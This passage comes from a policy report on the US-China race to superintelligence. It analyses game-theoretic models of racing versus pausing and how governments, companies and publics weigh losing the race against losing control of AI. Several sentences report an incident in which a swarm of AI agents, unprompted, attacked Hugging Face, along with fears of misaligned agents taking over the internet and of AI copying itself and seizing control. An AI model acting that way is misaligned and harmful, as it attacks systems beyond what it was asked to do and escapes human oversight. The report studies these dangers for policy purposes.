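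In all these models, racing and holding back are matters of degree, and somebody usually builds the technology in the end. The models are therefore more useful for working out how careful the competitors will be than whether two governments could agree to stop racing.

### A consolation prize large enough to permit restraint

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives two countries a simpler choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which includes whatever it gains by adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, uncontrolled AI and war between great powers.

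If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with a probability of x, which is below 0.5. Accelerating against a country that holds back therefore raises the chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and each win is worth A − B more than a loss. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose x is 0.3, A is 100 and c is 15. If the loser gets nothing, the left side is 20, which is more than 15. This is a limiting case, because Abraham and colleagues require B to be positive. If the loser gets 40, the left side is 12, which is less than 15. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

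| | Loser gets 0 | Loser gets 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 70 |
| It races alone | 55 | 67 |
| It holds back alone | 15 | 43 |
| Both race | 35 | 55 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In the second, a country that expects restraint does better by holding back (70) than by racing (67). Holding back becomes the better response to restraint when the loser's payoff passes 25.

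The higher payoff for the loser makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. A country that holds back gains 3 if its rival does the same and loses 12 if the rival races, so it needs to be at least 80% confident that the rival will hold back too. This threshold equals (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c, and would fall to 40% if the loser's payoff were 70.

Only the difference between A and B matters here. If AGI were worth 50 more to both the winner and the loser, neither country would have more reason to hold back. The cost of losing also matters less when racing does little to improve a country's chance of winning. If x were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the left side would be 10 even if the loser got nothing, and mutual restraint would already be stable.

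If its rival is certain to race, a country does better by racing too, whenever B is below A. This is because Abraham and colleagues assume that c is just as large when one country accelerates as when both do, so once the rival has accelerated, holding back makes nobody safer and only reduces the country's chance of winning. They list this assumption among those that future work could change.

They also extend the game over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If the loser gets nothing, racing alone is worth 5 more than mutual restraint when AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint is still stable if a country earns about 0.6 more per round by keeping to the slower pace. With a 50% chance, it would have to earn 5 more. The fear of losing therefore matters more as AGI gets closer.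 It isn't obvious that the slower pace would earn more in the meantime, though, since faster development should also bring profitable products sooner.

### What it takes to stop alone

Roussel and colleagues model the chance of catastrophe separately from its cost. As before, W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of losing control. Each state either pauses, which gives a safety level s of 1, or races, which lowers s to 0.85. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is therefore 15%, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ (sigma), which measures technological uncertainty. The winner depends almost entirely on capability and speed when σ is low, and more on luck when σ is high.

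One analysis describes four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause. In Preemption, both race because they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to, which makes the situation a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leading state pauses, but the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

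A state does better to join a mutual pause if C is at least

W(1 − exp(−b))P / (1 − s) − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if C is at least

sW(exp(b) − 1)P / (1 − s) − 1.

Here P is the rival's chance of winning if both states pause, and b, the boost from racing, is (1 − s)/σ. For two equally capable states with σ = 0.1, P is 0.5 and b is 1.5. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a mutual pause requires a C of about 1.59. If W is 0.7, it requires only about 0.81. Pausing alone requires a C of about 8.9 when W is 1 and 5.9 when W is 0.7.

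Because L is 1 − W/(1 + C), these four numbers reduce to two thresholds on the 0-to-1 scale. A mutual pause is stable when L is above about 0.61, and pausing alone makes sense when L is above about 0.90. Between the two thresholds, pausing makes sense only if a state is confident enough that its rival will pause too. The confidence required is about 85% at an L of 0.65, 48% at 0.75 and 15% at 0.85.

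Stopping alone requires a high L because it reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly. If both states race, that risk is 15%. If one stops, the other keeps racing with the same 15% chance of losing control, so the overall risk falls only because the state that paused might still win. It falls to about 12%, while the pausing state's chance of coming first drops from 50% to 18%. In the first section's example, conceding made sense at an L of only 0.64 because the rival took more care once it had no competitor. A government that expects its rival to take more care in this way should put much less weight on the 0.90 figure.

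When one side leads, the laggard's fear of losing matters most. Suppose one state would win 73% of the time if both did the same thing. With W at 1, the leader would join a mutual pause once C reached about 0.4, but the laggard would need a C of about 2.8. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold to about 1.7. The leader's falls below zero, so it would join a mutual pause even if catastrophe were no worse than total defeat. If mutual restraint fails because defeat seems intolerable, the state that thinks it is behind will probably be the one that refuses to pause.

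Uncertainty can matter as much as the cost of losing. Between equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the C needed for a mutual pause to about 0.76, a slightly larger drop than cutting W to 0.7 produces. It lowers the C needed to stop alone much more, from 8.9 to about 2.2. Both fall because neither side wants to take a 15% risk for an advantage that may not decide the race.

The model leaves out governments with a negative L. Under the same formulas, these governments would race in every case considered here, so leaving them out makes restraint look somewhat easier than it might be.

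### A pause that nobody loses

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, concludes that a mutual pause is stable once the chance of doom is high enough, no matter how bad losing would be.

Hunter Ash argues that states can't deter each other from using superintelligence as they can with nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but Ash thinks that building a superintelligence amounts to using it. If a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concludes that holding back makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

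In the post's model, nothing happens if nobody builds, and both sides get 0. If one side builds, it wins with an aligned AI or loses control and dooms everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first. Let W now be the value of winning, instead of the winner's advantage, let D be the negative value of doom, and let q be the chance that whoever builds first loses control. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W + qD. This is below 0, so that neither side would break a mutual pause, when

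q > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, q only has to exceed 10%. The value of losing doesn't appear in the formula, because a state that breaks a mutual pause wasn't in danger of losing before it did so.

Ash's worry still matters, because a state considering a pause can't be certain that the rival will pause too. Let Z be the value of losing. A state that pauses against a racing rival gets (1 − q)Z + qD. If it races instead, it gets (1 − q)(W + Z)/2 + qD. Pausing has therefore cost it

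h = (1 − q)(W − Z) / 2.

Pausing when the rival also pauses saves it the expected loss from building alone, which is

g = q|D| − (1 − q)W.

It should pause if its confidence in the rival is at least h/(h + g). With W at 1, D at −9 and a 20% chance of doom, g is 1. The confidence it needs then depends heavily on Z:

| Value of losing (Z) | L | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than if nobody builds) | 0.9 | 29% |
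| −1 (as bad as winning is good) | 0.8 | 44% |
| −9 (as bad as doom) | 0 | 80% |

Even a government that thinks losing the race is as bad as extinction should pause if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will pause too. It would never pause while its rival went ahead, but pausing together doesn't mean conceding the race.

Near the threshold, a state needs a lot of trust in its rival to hold back, even if losing would be mild. With a 12% chance of doom, it must be 69% confident that its rival will also hold back if losing is worth 0, and 96% confident if losing is as bad as doom. With a 50% chance of doom, 38% confidence is enough even if losing is as bad as doom. A government that wanted a pause could therefore try to make defeat less frightening, or try to convince its rival that the danger of losing control was greater than the rival had thought.

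The 10% threshold assumes that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter questions this ratio because an elderly leader may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. The post's author replies that most people in government aren't thinking about that, but the commenter expects them to start at about the same time as they take extinction seriously. If they do, the value of winning (W) rises, and so does the threshold. Life without superintelligence also looks worse to someone who thinks superintelligence could save them from dying.

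A milder defeat can even make a pause less attractive. If losing is worth 0 instead of −1, one side gains from a race and the other loses nothing unless somebody loses control. At a chance of doom below about 5%, both governments would rather race than have nobody build. The post mentions this case only in passing, but it shows that lowering the stakes doesn't always encourage restraint.

In the model, a state that is certain its rival will build has a reason to race whenever Z is below W. With the numbers above and a defeat worth 0, racing is still better by 0.4. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar among companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are enough companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account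 of the paper, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would reach a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. Her explanation requires only that losing be worse than winning. Even a tolerable defeat might therefore do little to stop a race that everyone already expects.

### Why the models disagree about losing

In the RAND model and Roussel and colleagues' model, the stability of a mutual pause depends on how bad losing would be, but in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* it does not. The three differ because of their assumptions about what will happen during the pause.

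In the first two models, one side still wins when both hold back. Two equal countries at the baseline pace each have a 50% chance of losing, and either can reduce its chance by speeding up. The worse defeat would be, the more reason a country has to do so. In the post's model, neither state loses if both pause, so breaking the pause doesn't reduce a state's risk of defeat.

How bad defeat is can determine whether a pause is stable. Suppose the post's numbers still hold, including the 20% chance of doom, but a pause might end with one side safely building superintelligence, and either side is equally likely to be the one that does. If defeat is as bad as doom, the average of winning and losing is −4. Breaking the pause is worth −1, so the pause is unstable if it has more than a 25% chance of ending that way. If defeat is only as bad as winning is good, the average is 0, and the pause is stable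 however likely that outcome is.

Neither assumption fits every proposal. Roussel and colleagues start from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 appeal by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. Nobody would win while the prohibition lasted, as in the post, but somebody might after it ended, as in the other two models. A leader who expected to be out of office by then might not care much who won, but a party that expected to govern for another fifty years probably would. For that party, the terms on which the prohibition ended could matter as much as the prohibition itself. For example, if the powers agreed in advance to build superintelligence together, there might never be a loser.

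### Differing beliefs and persistent losers

In all four models, both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real governments may disagree, and one optimistic government is enough to cause a race. Suppose that Washington puts the chance of doom at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, and that both value winning (W) at 1 and doom (D) at −9. Beijing values building alone at 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, so it would break any pause. Washington would much prefer a mutual pause, but if it understands Beijing's view, it has no reason to expect one and races too. If the estimates were reversed, Washington would break the pause.

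Differences over how bad losing would be can have the same effect even when both sides agree about doom. If Beijing thinks defeat is as bad as extinction and Washington thinks it is only as bad as winning is good, Beijing needs to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back, and Washington 44%. Inspections that made each side 60% confident would satisfy Washington but not Beijing. Washington would then have to doubt that Beijing would hold back, even if both had sincerely agreed to do so. Each side therefore needs to know how bad the other thinks defeat would be, but both have reasons to exaggerate. A government may call defeat unbearable in the hope of frightening its rival into better terms, but this also makes its own promise to pause harder to believe.

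Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both list differing beliefs as future work. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study competitors who don't know each other's capabilities, which is a separate issue from differing beliefs.

The models also end when the first AI arrives, although a losing state might keep building its own AI. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent all later ones. In the comments, its author accepts that if a loser's misaligned AI could still cause doom, pausing might be the better choice whatever the rival did.

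Using the same numbers, suppose instead that each AI has its own 20% chance of escaping control and that one escape is enough for doom. The risk is 20% if one side builds and 36% if both do. Holding back against a racing rival then makes sense whenever losing is better than about −2.3 (an L of about 0.67). Under the original assumption, holding back never made sense. So whether a state should ever stop alone can depend on whether it thinks its own project would still be dangerous after it had lost.

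A loser that kept developing AI might also do better than the models allow. If it built its own aligned AI a year later and the winner hadn't stopped it, it might recover much of its independence, and its first defeat would matter less. The winner would have good reason to prevent this, perhaps by sabotage or force. None of the four models includes war as a separate outcome with its own probability, although Abraham and colleagues count great-power conflict among the dangers covered by c. The models therefore largely leave out Katzke and Futerman's objection that a race could end in war before anyone won it.

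The models also give a state the same payoff for losing whether it raced or held back. But a winner might treat the loser more harshly after years of bitter contest than if it had never felt threatened. If the payoff for losing were 0 after holding back and −5 after racing, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to build, again assuming a 20% chance of doom. On the other hand, a state with a nearly finished AI of its own might have more to bargain with than one that had stopped years earlier, which would favour racing.

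## How governments and publics rank the two dangers

Governments don't publish a value for L, and their officials rarely discuss both dangers together. Researchers have to infer their ranking from interviews, plans and negotiating positions, most of which served some other purpose.

### Washington

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether Americans would find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China didn't.

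Someone who expects slavery presumably puts L low, but Vance was speaking off the cuff and didn't say which outcome he would choose. He doubted whether China would pause too. If he expected China to carry on, he could have given the same answer even while thinking uncontrolled AI far worse than Chinese rule.

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The plan's first line states that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan also acknowledges that people poorly understand how advanced models work internally, and it recommends research on interpreting and controlling them. The main concern there is that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict, which is very different from the danger of a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

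Some of Trump's officials understood the race differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology instead of Chinese. Transformer reports that his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had almost disproved. An official who thinks this sees defeat as a loss of exports and influence and gives little thought to loss of control, so he can favour racing without having any view on L.

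Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei had called for one. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that he said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that "whoever wins AI wins". He seems to rank losing the race as the worse danger because he discounts the risk of losing control. His remarks don't show what he would do if he thought that risk was 20%.

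Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has addressed both dangers. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard, which makes a Chinese lead the safety problem. By November he was preparing for talks with Beijing, and in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". According to the same article, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at his September summit with Xi Jinping because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

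### Beijing

Chinese leaders speak more readily about AI escaping control. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver can't confidently press the accelerator without working brakes, and he warned against reckless competition between countries. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and called for it to be safe, reliable and controllable. An official 2024 framework on AI safety goes further, listing the possibility of AI systems one day copying themselves, acquiring resources and competing with humans for control.

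In Chinese policy, though, "controllable" can describe either a chatbot that never criticises the Party or a system that never resists being shut down. Beijing's economic plans also aim to spread AI through factories and hospitals. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which does not suggest that it expects AI to seize power.

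If Chinese officials believe this, they may not think a superintelligence race is happening, and then neither danger would seem pressing to them. Transformer's strongest evidence is that Beijing had not pooled the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state programme would probably need. But a government can change such a policy much faster than its view of what defeat would mean.

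In an editorial responding to Amodei's September essay, the state-backed *Global Times* accused him of defending Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and said that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay.

The experts quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* mostly complain about business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants to protect his company from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, finds it contradictory to ask China for cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. Neither describes an American victory as conquest or the end of Communist rule. Taken at face value, their complaints suggest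 a fairly high L, where losing means being shut out of chips, models and rule-making.

These Chinese statements can't be taken at face value. An official or scholar in Beijing can't easily discuss in public how the Party might fall, let alone whether that would be worse than a runaway AI. The fear that would lower L most for the Party is therefore the least likely to appear in print. *Global Times* also has an obvious reason to present two harms as one, since it claims that Washington could remedy both by lifting its restrictions.

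### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk about AI. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. After the summit later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

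*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks between the two countries a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind because he dislikes the word "artificial", so the name is no evidence that either government has accepted that a system far beyond human ability might escape everyone's control.

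The planned agenda was modest. Bessent wanted to exchange testing methods and prevent misunderstandings. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that either government might notify the other when an autonomous AI agent breaks into computers on its territory. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow, partly because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

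The next exchange was due in November, when Trump and Xi were to meet at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. By 17 November it had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting despite new friction over chips. It is unclear whether the AI teams held their exchange at the same time.

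Agreeing to an incident channel hardly weakens a government's position in the race, so it reveals little about L. A state that thought defeat as bad as extinction would still want to know whether a cyberattack came from its rival's army or from a rogue agent. Talks between the governments could reveal more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks of advanced AI. That would help each side judge how likely the other thinks a disaster is, which is one of the unknowns in the race models, but not how bad the other thinks defeat would be.

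### The people building the systems

Amodei weighs the two dangers more openly than most officials do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing down partly because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. His other reason is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

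*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by as much time as they are ahead of Chinese ones. He says a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" for two reasons. Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided these risks, China could use AI, for example in drones, to dominate democracies militarily.

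Only the second reason bears on L. The first concerns the chance that a Chinese victory would end in loss of control, so someone could share Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead and still put L quite high. Bauschard accuses Amodei of assuming that AI is hard to control at home and easy to control in China, but the passage Bauschard quotes allows for both possibilities. Bauschard's better objection is that Amodei doesn't explain how a lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

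Amodei's limit doesn't imply that he thinks defeat nearly as bad as disaster either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has used up its whole lead on safety but is still certain to come first, with an 80% chance of keeping control. Another month of delay would cut its chance of coming first to 95% but raise the chance that the winner keeps control to 81%. The delay is worth it only if L is above about 0.75. If it raised the chance of control to 83% instead, it would be worth it at any L above about 0.28. A person who stops slowing down at that point may simply think that another month would add very little safety.

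Amodei's other writing suggests he takes the political danger seriously for its own sake. In January 2026 he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, and he named AI companies as the next source of risk after authoritarian governments. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead because the Chinese Communist Party is the regime best able to use advanced AI to entrench itself. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the same sentence he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

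That promise doesn't necessarily imply a high L, even though it means standing aside while authoritarian states might continue. A company that is sure its own AI would escape gives up no chance of a safe win by stopping. The promise doesn't cover the hard case, in which a company gives itself a 60% chance of keeping control while a less careful rival is close behind.

Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he named two main risks: humans losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. The second could happen in the United States as easily as in China.

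ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes a personal essay by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Chinese readers mostly applauded. But Liu says he keeps working because other companies' models would improve even if he stopped. He would have that reason to race even if he thought losing was only mildly unpleasant.

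All these people have commercial interests. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up; one official concluded this was a sales pitch. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers whom his proposals would restrict. Liu's employer gives its models away, so an essay against closed models doesn't hurt its business. They may all be sincere, but these interests make their public rankings weaker evidence.

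### What the public says

American polls show strong support for caution, although the questions only partly match the choice that governments face.

In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter regulation, asked Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach to AI and moving as fast as possible so that the United States would be the first country to get extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A respondent who mainly feared China could therefore choose it without considering loss of control a greater danger than losing the race.

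Gallup put a more neutral question to just over 3,100 American adults in the spring of 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The result is harder to dismiss because the sponsor wants America to stay ahead. However, Gallup asked people to weigh safety against slower development, not against losing to a rival. A large majority in the same survey also thought it important for American AI to be more advanced than other countries', so many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead, and haven't had to choose between them.

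In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI itself. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. This result comes closest to this report's subject, but it measures support for a restriction that would bind rivals too. People who want the whole world to wait may still want their own country to race if others don't wait.

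In other countries, pollsters have asked more about trust than about this choice. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of its Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% of its American respondents. The Chinese sample was online and more urban than the country as a whole, and opinions of today's products may not carry over to superintelligence. Still, if the difference is real, the Chinese public may need more persuading that loss of control is likely. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. Many people outside the two powers apparently see an American victory as only somewhat better than a Chinese one.

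Respondents to these questions never had to choose between life under a rival's AI and a disaster that killed everyone. Gallup did offer such a choice in Cold War Britain with its "Red than dead" question, and almost half of the respondents refused to answer. Pollsters could use a better method from health economists, who measure how bad an illness is by asking people to choose between living with it and taking a gamble between full health and death. A pollster could offer a choice between a certain safe loss and a gamble that gives a safe win with probability p and extinction otherwise. A respondent's L is the value of p at which she finds the two options equally good. If she would accept at most a 10% risk of extinction to escape Chinese dominance, her L is 0.9.

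People judge unfamiliar risks badly, so poll answers would be rough. They would also depend on whether the pollster described Chinese dominance as lost prestige or as occupation, an effect worth testing.

### War games

War games can put officials under some pressure that polls can't. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, players lead governments and technology companies through years of competition. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games held over four years and found that races made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last.

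This pattern fits a trust dilemma, but it doesn't show how bad the players thought defeat would be. Losing the game had no real consequences for them, and a game designed to teach the dangers of racing may get players who already believe racing is dangerous.

Games have one advantage over history, though, because the organisers know the odds and can change them. They could run the same crisis with a 5% and a 40% chance of losing control, with and without reliable inspections, and with a winner who promised mild or harsh terms. If teams raced less only when the terms were milder, fear of defeat was probably driving the race.

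### Three ways to read a decision to race

In the real world, a state that races may think defeat nearly as bad as extinction, think loss of control unlikely, or expect its rival to race regardless. The three governments below choose between conceding and racing, and each has an even chance of coming first if it races. The numbers are invented.

| Reason for racing | L | Chance of control if it concedes | Chance of control if it races | Value of conceding | Value of racing |
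|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears defeat | 0.2 | 90% | 70% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Sees little danger | 0.9 | 99% | 97% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Distrusts the rival | 0.9 | 70% | 70% | 0.63 | 0.67 |

All three race, even though two of them think losing control would be ten times as bad as subordination. They differ in what news would change their minds.

If research convinced the second government that the figures in the first row were correct, it would concede, because conceding would be worth 0.81 and racing 0.67. Bad news about safety wouldn't persuade the first government to concede. Even if racers kept control of the AI only 40% of the time, racing would be worth 0.24 to it and conceding 0.18. Better terms for the loser would sway it. Good evidence that an unopposed rival would take care would sway the third government, because its estimate of the chance that the AI stays under control after it concedes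 would rise to 90%.

New evidence of the danger changed Amodei's mind about a slowdown. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, he thought one made little sense. In 2026, after seeing AI speed up its own development and the agents attack Hugging Face, he supported one as far as competition with China allowed. Trump rejected a slowdown even after the attack. That could mean he fears losing the race more than uncontrolled AI, but he also said the warnings were exaggerated, so he may simply doubt the danger. A person's response to an incident shows which danger they fear more only if they accept the incident as a warning.

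ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies trail American ones by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 months if they couldn't follow them. Much of that difference comes from distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies kept new models to themselves for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on limited data, and may already be out of date because American companies have added safeguards against distillation.

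If the estimates are roughly right, Washington could slow down somewhat without relying on Beijing's goodwill. An administration that had refused to slow down only because it expected China to catch up should then become more willing to do so. If it accepted the estimates and was still no more willing, it probably had another reason for refusing.

An offer of a mutual pause with good inspections would be a stronger test. In the model where nobody loses during a pause, even a government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction should accept once it is confident enough that its rival will comply. Refusing would suggest that it saw little danger or wanted very badly to win. The test is less conclusive if a pause might end with one side safely ahead, because a government that feared defeat would then also have a reason to refuse.

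Budgets might also show which danger a government takes more seriously, since governments spend money on the dangers they believe in. A government that feared a rival's obedient superintelligence would protect its nuclear forces and networks, while one that feared its own AI would pay for ways to detect a rogue system and shut down the data centres running it. But some spending would serve both purposes, and much of the spending would be secret. Minutes and intelligence estimates would be better evidence, but historians usually get them decades later.

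Even if we could interpret a state's conduct perfectly, we would mostly learn what its leaders value. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump assured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a former American president can expect a comfortable retirement under almost any outcome short of conquest or extinction. Xi has no fixed term. If an American victory brought down the Party, he could lose his freedom or his life, while most Chinese families might see little change or even be better off. The two men could therefore agree about every probability and still disagree widely about how bad losing would be, and neither man's view would necessarily match that of the people he governs.

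## Whether making defeat less costly would slow the race

A government that races because it fears defeat might race less if the loser could count on its security and a share of the gains. Each side would then have less reason to cut corners on safety. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to sharing money and technology. A state that trusts the leader to share might gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by gambling on a race. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, narrowing the gap between winner and loser also makes a mutual pause easier to keep.

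States could narrow that gap by fixing shares in advance, limiting what a winner may do, or leaving the loser able to defend itself. They could also try to convince leaders that defeat would be milder than they expect.

### Shares fixed in advance

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits. The companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would win, when the promise would cost each one little because it would probably never have to pay. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing until its yearly profits reach 0.1% of world output. It then owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of any above 10%.

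If world output were $110 trillion and one company earned 5% of it, the company would owe about $890 billion a year, roughly four times what rich countries now give in foreign aid. Divided among everyone on Earth, that is about $110 each, which would do little to make up for a country's loss of independence. The scheme would matter much more if AI had first made the world many times richer.

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment* (2025) proposes letting outsiders own part of the winning company. Private companies would develop advanced AI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares. A Chinese state fund that owned part of the leading American company would gain if that company won. The fund would have to pay for the shares, though, and trust American courts to uphold its ownership.

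OpenAI's history shows how such promises can weaken. It originally capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, although the non-profit kept about a quarter of the company. Governments have a poor record too. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023.

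Most recent work on sharing AI's benefits is about countries that aren't in the race. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the billions of people, especially outside the rich world, whom AI development may leave behind. That is a good reason to share, but sharing with Brazil doesn't make China less afraid of losing to the United States. Sharing could even become part of that rivalry. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that the rivalry already influences how AI's benefits spread, and both governments have offered poorer countries help with AI partly to win their support.

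Trade could serve the same purpose as aid. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries' compliance with AI standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which would make it expensive to stay uncertified. This would work well on a country that needs foreign AI, but less well on one that can build its own.

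The effect also depends on what the leader shares. Money and medicines improve life after defeat without helping the loser build superintelligence. Sharing chips, training methods or advanced models would help the loser build it, and Dennis and colleagues warn that this could tempt a state to race when it would otherwise have given up. In the race model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a competitor is most dangerous when it is slightly behind, and sharing technology could move a competitor that is far behind into that position.

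### Limits on what the winner may do

A rival government probably cares more about survival than income. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy another state's independence, even if it could do so easily. They want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first, but the same assurances would also make losing the race less frightening, provided the United States kept control of its AI.

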